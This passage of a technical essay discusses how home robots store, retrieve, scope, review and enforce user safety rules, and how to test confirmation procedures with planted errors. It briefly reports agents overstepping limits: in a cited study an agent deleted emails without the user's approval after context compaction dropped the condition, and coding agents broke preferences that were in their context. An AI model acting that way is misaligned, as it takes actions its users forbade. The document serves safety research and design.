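To bring that below 5%, the robot would have to retrieve the rule 99.7% of the time. Real tasks also aren't independent. The robot might always retrieve the rule for "fetch the laundry" but never for "vacuum the hallway". It would then ignore the gate every time it vacuumed, even though its average retrieval rate could still be 95%.

Keep-out rules are also hard to find by the usual search methods, because they concern things the robot isn't handling. MEMO scores each saved entry by how closely its action and its object match the current ones:

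$$
r = \frac{\lambda_1 \cos(q_{\text{act}}, v_{\text{act}}) + \lambda_2 \cos(q_{\text{obj}}, v_{\text{obj}})}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}
$$

*q* stands for the current action and object, *v* for the saved ones, cos for their similarity in meaning, and the *λ*s for weights. Suppose the robot is about to carry the laundry basket and both weights are 1. A tip about lifting the basket by both handles might score 0.9 for the action and 1.0 for the object, or 0.95 overall. The gate rule, saved under "drive" and "baby gate", might score 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.3 overall. The software would retrieve the tip but not the rule.

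Both systems have a way around this. DROC can retrieve user preferences and the robot's limits for any task. MEMO files general advice, such as staying a safe height above the table, under a key that all tasks share. The gate rule would be available to other tasks if the language model classed it as general, but the model could just as easily file it as a detail of the laundry task.

In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how similarity search affects safety rules in simulated household tasks. Their rules apply when the scene and the robot's next action match an exact pattern, such as a fragile object on a counter that the robot is about to wipe. A run counted as a safe success if the robot finished the task and dealt with every hazard.

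| How the robot found its safety rules | Safe success | Task finished |
|---|---|---|
| No safety memory | 18.4% | 69.3% |
| Similarity search | 24.0% | 62.0% |
| Exact pattern | 48.7% | 71.3% |

Similarity search lost most of the safety benefit and made the robot worse at its tasks, which the researchers attributed to irrelevant rules distracting the planner. But exact patterns need a fixed vocabulary. The researchers' system derived its rules in advance from general safety principles, using labels such as "flammable" and "heat source". It would have no label for "Grandma's rug", which a household might care about.

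### Training a model to pick the rules that apply

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* tests whether a trained model can choose better than similarity search. Its benchmark has an explicit "constraint space" of 93 written safety rules for work on tabletops. A VLM describes the scene in words, and a small model combines the description with the task to decide which rules apply. That model represents each rule as a point *x*<sub>i</sub> and draws a boundary, given by *w* and *b*, for the current task and scene. It selects the rules on the positive side:

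$$
\frac{w \cdot x_i + b}{\lVert w \rVert} > 0
$$

A planner receives the selected rules and writes a plan. Then a VLM called the inspector passes or fails it. If the plan fails, the inspector rewrites the list of applicable rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot calls for human help.

In 150 new combinations of task and scene, the trained model found 37% of the rules that applied, and 40% of the rules it selected were relevant. Similarity search, set to return the same number of rules, found 24%, and 26% of its selections were relevant. The trained model selected exactly the right set in only four of the 150 cases.

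Across 390 checks in unfamiliar scenes, the inspector made the right pass-or-fail decision 90% to 97.7% of the time, depending on the underlying VLM. These figures count both unsafe plans that passed and safe plans that failed as errors, so the share of unsafe plans that passed could be higher than 10%. When the inspector correctly failed a plan, its full correction matched the expected one in 35% to 67% of cases.

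The researchers also ran the whole system on 50 scenes, in five groups of ten, and let it learn between groups. A person judged the final plan both safe and complete in three scenes in the first group, then four, two, two and five. Some of the other plans may have been safe but unfinished. Ten scenes per group are too few to show whether the system improved.

Another problem for a family is that parents would never see the new rules, because the inspector proposes them and another AI model approves them. The system also works on plans and does not replace a controller that limits the robot's motion.

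A designer could make the selection more cautious by moving the boundary so that more rules fall on the positive side. If the boundary moved far enough, the robot would enforce all 93 rules, so it would miss none.

### Keeping every rule active

That limit is quite practical for a rule that forbids a patch of floor. The safety filter can keep the gate's patch loaded all the time, and the patch has no effect while the robot is upstairs. Even a robot that loads rules one room at a time only has to look up which room it is in. The lookup can fail if the robot is wrong about its location, but it doesn't depend on whether "laundry" resembles "gate". Rules without a fixed place, such as "don't carry hot drinks near the toddler", should stay loaded everywhere.

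Clutter matters more when a language model has to read the rules as text. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on coding agents. They took 19 tasks with 29 checks from one user's history of corrections and tested five ways of giving the user's preferences to six models.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections from a memory search | 42.5% |
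| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the result | 70.1% |

Giving the agent all 29 rules was not measurably worse than giving it only the relevant ones. In later tests with simulated users, leaving out irrelevant rules reduced violations slightly, by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. The memory search did worse than either set of rules, which may be partly because it returned past corrections with their context instead of rules.

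The more important finding for robots is that agents often broke rules that were in their context. Checks helped but still left about 30% of the preferences unmet. Coding preferences can be hard to check, whereas a safety filter can calculate whether the robot is within half a metre of a gate. The filter should therefore receive the rule directly. The planner can also receive it as text, so that it chooses routes the filter won't interrupt.

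Text that a designer expects to stay in the model's input can also disappear. When a conversation grows too long for the input, many agents replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions with software agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A correction such as "Stay away from the baby gate" tells a robot what not to do, so it could be lost in the same way.

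In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The summary of the conversation kept that condition in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the condition. When the user restated it after the summary, unauthorised deletions fell to 13% of sessions. In separate tests reported in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, summaries kept an average of only 17% of user constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them outside the summary preserved most of them.

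Pinned text still may not reach the part of the robot that controls its motion. The home robot system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) keeps lasting user instructions in text files. These files inform the planner but can't control the robot directly, which prevents a bad note from moving it. Separate software on the robot runs the real-time safety checks. If the gate rule existed only in the text files, the planner might follow it, but the safety checks wouldn't enforce it. The designer also has to connect the confirmed record to the filter.

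Conflicts between rules are harder to avoid than clutter. Any of the 2,556 pairs among 72 active constraints could conflict, as the gate and the shoe rack did in the hallway. The family can't be expected to foresee these conflicts, but the software can test for them. Before it saves a new rule, it can add the region to the map and calculate whether the robot can still reach the laundry, the kitchen and its charger. If not, it can tell the parent at once which rules block the way. It should still enforce the new rule in the meantime.

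### Too narrow and too wide

An always-active rule can still have the wrong scope. If the software stores the parent's sentence as "this gate, today", the robot stays away from the stair gate until midnight but passes close to the bars the next morning. If the software stores it as "all gates, forever", the robot stays away from the stair gate but also won't go through the kitchen doorway.

The errors grow as the household changes. Suppose the family moves the stair gate to the study door without telling the robot. Two years later they take it down because the child is old enough not to need it.

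| What the software saved | After the gate moves | After the gate comes down |
|---|---|---|
| This gate, today | no protection, since the rule ended on the first night | no effect |
| This patch of floor, for ever | study door unprotected, foot of the stairs closed | foot of the stairs closed |
| This gate, until changed | patch follows the gate, if the robot recognises it | no gate to avoid, but the rule is still on file |
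| All gates, for ever | study door protected, kitchen doorway also closed | robot avoids every gate it meets, even one for a dog |

"This gate, until changed" is probably the best default. It requires the software to attach the rule to the gate as an object rather than to a set of coordinates. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a memory of this kind, which stores objects and their relationships and updates as the robot looks around. In one example, the robot remembers that a power strip is nearby and moves a plant away before watering it.

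The memory also has to include objects that are out of sight. When Sima and colleagues rebuilt the robot's record of the scene from scratch at every step, safe success fell from 48.7% to 40.0%, partly because hazards dropped out of the record once the camera turned away. A robot with that flaw could lose its record of the gate while reversing towards it.

Rules based on labels easily cover new objects, but they can also apply where nobody wanted them. Sima and colleagues' rule about flammable things near heat applies to any cloth and any stove, as it should. A gate rule written for everything labelled "child barrier" would protect a second gate as soon as the family bought it, but it would also close the kitchen doorway to the robot, even though the parent never wanted a rule there.

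Even the best default in the table fails if the gate was only a proxy for the danger, as it was when the toddler started playing on the unguarded bottom step. When the gate is missing, the robot can't tell whether the child has outgrown it or is now unprotected, so it should keep the old patch until a parent decides.

### When to ask how far a rule extends

The penalties from earlier sections give a rough answer: 20 for leaving a gate unprotected, 3 for blocking one needlessly and 1 for asking. Suppose a new gate appears at the study door, and *p* is the probability that the parent would want the rule to cover it. The expected costs are

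$$
\text{leave it out: } 20p, \qquad \text{cover it: } 3(1-p), \qquad \text{ask: } 1
$$

Asking is the best option when *p* is between 5% and about 67%. Below that range, the robot can leave the new gate alone. Above it, the robot can extend the rule and mention that it has done so.

The calculation also suggests waiting to ask until a case comes up. On the first day there is no gate at the study door, and a question about future gates would take up some of the parent's attention and might never matter. Once a new gate is there, the parent can look at it and answer easily. The robot can protect the gate while waiting for the reply.

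Whether a rule lasts beyond today is more urgent, because a wrong guess takes effect the next morning. If the parent gave no end time, the robot should assume a keep-out rule continues. It can ask that evening, "Should I keep away from the gate tomorrow too?"

Zhou and colleagues chose the opposite default for coding agents. Their system leaves a correction inactive if its meaning or scope is unclear, and a user's current instructions take precedence over saved rules. Both choices are reasonable for preferences about code, but a home robot with the same defaults would leave the gate unprotected until someone clarified the rule, and might treat "fetch the basket by the stairs" as permission to ignore the rule.

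Another of their steps would transfer better. Before the system activates an automatic check, it writes examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside its scope. A second model labels the examples without seeing the intended labels, and the system activates the check only if the labels match. For the gate rule, one example might be a robot that passes the kitchen gate at 20 centimetres. If the two models label it differently, the rule's scope is unclear and the example would make a good question for the parent. If the labels match, both could still rest on the same wrong assumption.

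### When to confirm an old rule again

A robot can't rely on its own uncertainty to detect that a rule is out of date. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), one version of an agent asked for clarification only before it acted, when it noticed an ambiguity. After the simulated users' preferences changed, it rarely asked, even though it was repeatedly wrong, because its memory gave it a clear answer. Versions that received feedback after acting recovered.

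A family can give such feedback about a rule that has become too strict, but may not notice one that no longer protects the right place. The robot should therefore ask for a review when it observes that the gate has moved, that a new gate has appeared, or that the toddler often plays somewhere the rule doesn't cover.

A calendar can catch rules that have merely become unnecessary. Suppose a question costs *c*, an outdated rule costs *k* for each month it stays in force, and the chance that the rule goes out of date in any month is *h*. With a review every *T* months, an outdated rule lasts about *T*/2 months before someone removes it, so the monthly cost is roughly

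$$
\frac{c}{T} + \frac{h\,k\,T}{2}
$$

which is lowest at

$$
T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h\,k}}
$$

If families use a stair gate for about 24 months, *h* is roughly 1/24. With a penalty of 1 for asking the question and 3 for each month of needless detours, the best review interval is four months, which is why the record at the start of this section has a review date in July. If the needless rule concerned a corner the robot rarely visits, and its penalty were only 0.2 a month, the best interval would be more than 15 months. These numbers are invented, but they show why the interval should vary between constraints. Reviewing all 72 constraints every four months would mean 216 questions a year, and the parent would soon stop reading them.

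A protective rule shouldn't expire on its review date, because the robot would then be relaxing it without the confirmation that any other relaxation needs. Only rules that came with an end time, such as "keep off the floor until it's dry", should end without the robot asking, and even then it could first check that the floor is dry.

Keeping every rule in memory forever also causes problems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, when facts reversed over time, memories that only added entries did worse than no memory, while memories that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. When something contradicts a safety rule, the software should ask before revoking the rule, because a father who says "the stairs are fine now" may only mean that he has finished cleaning them.

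The saved reason makes the review question easier to answer. Two years later, the robot could ask, "You wanted me to keep away from the stair gate because your daughter reached through the bars. The gate has been gone for two weeks. Should I still keep half a metre from the foot of the stairs?" A parent asked only "Rule 14 is due for review. Keep it?" would have to remember what rule 14 was for.

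## Testing the whole procedure before relying on it

None of the studies described so far followed a safety rule from an ordinary user's spoken sentence, through that user's check, to the robot's motion. Manufacturers and hospitals can't multiply the studies' figures together, because those figures come from different people, tasks and software. To judge whether confirmation lowers risk, they have to test the whole procedure, using wrong rules whose correct versions they already know.

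### Planting wrong rules among correct ones

The researchers first need a record of what each participant meant. Suppose they invite parents to set up the laundry robot in a test flat with two baby gates and a doll behind the gate at the stairs. Each parent states some rules aloud, uses tape to mark where the robot must not go, and writes down when each rule applies. The parents do this before the robot shows its version of the rules, because otherwise they might copy its mistakes.

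The researchers then swap some of the correct constraint records for wrong ones. If the parent meant "keep out, stair gate, 0.5 m, every task", the swaps might be:

| Type of error | Planted record | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | move slowly near the stair gate | pass slowly within the doll's reach |
| Wrong object | keep out, kitchen gate, 0.5 m | avoid the kitchen doorway and pass close to the stairs |
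| Wrong extent | keep out, stair gate, 0.05 m | pass almost touching the bars |
| Wrong scope | keep out, stair gate, 0.5 m, laundry only | pass close to the bars when it vacuums |

Some of the planted regions should be too large, since those errors also cause problems for the family. Where possible, the researchers should copy errors the software has made. Invented errors may be easier to spot, which would make the check seem more effective than it is.

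The share of wrong rules in the test should also be realistic. In the three plan-checking experiments described earlier, 38% to 60% of the plans were flawed. Parents may look less carefully when only one rule in 20 is wrong.

Participants shouldn't know about the planted errors until the study is over. The consent form can say that the researchers are studying how people set up a robot and will explain the full purpose afterwards. Because some approved rules will be wrong, the robot needs a separate speed limit and a researcher with a stop button. The researcher should stay out of sight if possible, since parents may check less carefully when a professional seems to be watching.

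A comparison group should use the same robot without the read-back. Some parents will notice a mistake just by watching the robot drive past the stairs, and those cases shouldn't be counted as an effect of the read-back.

For each group, the researchers record the catch rate, the false rejections, the time spent and the robot's motion afterwards. They should report the catch rate separately for each type of error, because a map may reveal nearly all the wrong objects but none of the wrong scopes. They should also check what replaced each rejected rule. A parent who rejects the patch at the kitchen gate and then accepts a five-centimetre patch at the stairs has caught the error, but the robot can still come within the toddler's reach.

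A single session measures people at their most attentive. The same families should therefore use the robot for several weeks, with a few planted errors each week among the ordinary prompts. The catch rate will fall if approving has become a habit, but it could also rise as people learn what the robot tends to get wrong. When somebody catches a planted error, the researchers should not reveal that it was planted, or the participant will start looking for others.

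### A worked example with 1,000 rules

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose families state 1,000 rules and the software misreads 80. The robot flags 40 of the 80 as uncertain and asks about them, which corrects all but four. It reads back the other 40 along with the 920 correct rules. People catch 40% of the errors in this group, which leaves 24, so 28 rules are still wrong at the end.

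With *W* misread rules, of which the robot asks about a share *q*, the number that remain is

$$
W\,\big[\,q\,r + (1-q)(1-c)\,\big] = 80\,\big[\,0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6\,\big] = 28
$$

where *r* is the share still wrong after a question and *c* is the catch rate.

Together, the questions and the read-back reduce the number of wrong rules from 80 to 28. But if people also reject 5% of the 920 correct rules during the read-back, the families lose 46 rules they wanted, which is more than the 28 wrong ones that remain. Questions alone would have left 44 wrong rules and lost no correct ones. Adding the read-back removes 16 wrong rules and 46 correct ones, so by a simple count it does more harm than good. It would break even at a false rejection rate of about 1.7%.

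To see which stage most repays improvement, suppose the designers could halve one kind of failure at a time:

| Improvement | Wrong rules left | Correct rules lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 46 |
| Software misreads 40 rules instead of 80 | 14 | 48 |
| People miss 30% of errors at read-back instead of 60% | 16 | 46 |
| Robot fails to ask about 20 misread rules instead of 40 | 18 | 46 |
| Two rules stay wrong after a question instead of four | 26 | 46 |
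| People reject 2.5% of correct rules instead of 5% | 28 | 23 |

Halving the false rejections saves 23 rules, more than any other change. It may also be the easiest change to make, because the software doesn't have to delete a rule as soon as somebody rejects it. The robot could treat a rejection like any other request to relax a rule, and keep the rule in force until the parent confirms the change. If this saved nine out of ten of the correct rules that were rejected, only about five would be lost, and the read-back would be worth having.

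Among the other changes, better translation helps most, but the table's estimate holds only if it removes both kinds of misreading equally. A newer language model might mainly fix the sentences that the old one flagged as doubtful. If the robot would have asked about all 40 of the corrected misreadings, 24 wrong rules would remain instead of 14, compared with only four if it had misread all 40 confidently. Developers should therefore count confident errors separately when they compare models.

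In this example, questions also take less time per error than read-backs. At ten seconds each, the 960 read-backs take 160 minutes and catch 16 errors, or one every ten minutes. At 20 seconds each, the 40 questions take about 13 minutes and correct 36 errors. A real robot would also ask about some rules it had understood correctly. Even with four needless questions for every useful one, each corrected error would take less than two minutes.

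These counts weight all rules equally, but a real evaluation should weight each error by the harm it could do and replace the 40% with a measured figure.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose people catch every planted error in a trial run. The true miss rate could still be well above zero, because a small sample may happen to contain none of the misses. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

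$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Twenty trials without a miss are therefore consistent with a miss rate as high as roughly 15%, and it takes about 300 trials without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. A single miss in those 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the researchers would then need around 475 trials in total, with no further misses, to get it back below 1%.

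If each participant checks 72 constraints and a realistic 5% of them are wrong, each sees an average of 3.6 errors. A study with 300 planted errors would therefore need about 84 participants, who would check more than 6,000 constraints in total. If the errors were split evenly among the four types, there would be 75 of each. Catching all 75 wrong-scope errors would show only that people miss fewer than 4% of errors of that type. Showing a miss rate below 1% for every type would take about 1,200 planted errors and more than 330 participants.

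It is tempting to save money by showing 30 errors to each of ten people, but one person's answers resemble each other. Somebody who never looks at the hours in a record will miss every error in them. A common correction divides the number of trials by

$$
1 + (m-1)\,\rho
$$

where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's answers. With 30 errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about 44, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 7%.

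People are unlikely to catch everything, so most studies will estimate a catch rate somewhere in the middle, which takes fewer trials. If the rate is near 40%, 75 independent errors of one type give an estimate accurate to within about 11 percentage points, which is enough to tell a useful read-back from a useless one. Detecting a modest drop between the first day and the third week would take more trials.

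### Checking the robot's motion in simulation

A wrong record does harm only if it changes what the robot does, so the researchers also have to test how the robot moves. Driving a real robot past the stairs for every approved record would take months. In simulation, they can load each record into the safety filter, run several trips and check whether the robot followed the rule the parent intended.

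Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, present a tool that could do the measuring. It lists the quantities that a simulator can report, such as positions and contact forces, and lets the user write rules about them in signal temporal logic. While the simulated robot moves, the tool calculates a signed margin for each rule. A positive margin means that the robot kept the rule, a negative one that it broke the rule, and the size shows by how much. For the gate rule, the margin over a trip would be

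$$
\rho = \min_t \,\big(d(t) - 0.5\big)
$$

where *d*(*t*) is the distance in metres between the robot and the stair gate at time *t*. A robot that comes within 0.12 metres of the bars scores −0.38, while one that comes within 0.45 metres scores −0.05. Both broke the rule, but only the first is likely to be within the toddler's reach. If the rule applies only in the daytime, the minimum covers only the daytime part of the trip.

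The researchers must write this formula from the parent's tape marks, not from the robot's record. If the record wrongly names the kitchen gate and the formula repeats the mistake, the robot will get a perfect score even as it passes close to the stairs. The trips must also pass both gates, as with a previewed path, and should include every task.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit's own tests used robot arms and involved neither users nor planted misreadings, but they show why finishing a task is a poor measure of safety. Two learned control models turned on a stove and put a coffee pot on it in 49 and 50 of 50 runs. In 42 and 47 of those successes, the contact force exceeded a limit of 140 newtons as a robot finger pressed the stove's button. When the researchers changed the rule to allow brief rises up to 280 newtons, the violations fell to 15 and 12, although the robots' movements were exactly the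 same. A test of the gate rule could be equally sensitive to the chosen distance, so whoever runs it should settle on the intended rule before seeing any results.

They should also monitor the whole trip, not just its end. In another test, an arm successfully placed two mugs on plates in 47 runs. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let it continue for one more second each time, and the mugs stayed correctly placed throughout that second in only 16 of those runs.

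The tool reads exact positions from the simulator, but a real robot doesn't have exact positions. If the robot's camera would place the stair gate 30 centimetres too far to the left, a simulation that supplies the true position won't reveal the mistake. Mensah and Kress-Gazit leave physical robots, with their delayed and uncertain sensor readings, to future work. The researchers should therefore repeat a sample of the trips in the test flat, especially those where the simulated robot only just kept the rule.

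### What standards and EU law say about relying on users

Machinery standards have long treated the user's attention as a weak form of protection. ISO (2003), an earlier edition of the international standard on machine safety, puts safe design first because guards may fail and information for users "may not be followed". The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, similarly requires manufacturers to remove or reduce hazards by design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the remaining risks. Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and a parent's hurried "yes" seems to be such an error. Manufacturers must also prevent operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and autonomous mobile machines must perform their safety functions by themselves. A manufacturer would first have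 to establish whether the regulation covers its home robot. For personal care robots, ISO (2014) lists incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards, and BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1* describes a companion document with methods for testing how reliable those decisions are.

The EU AI Act deals with human oversight more directly. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely, but it sets no minimum catch rate. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, so the article no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must instead write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.
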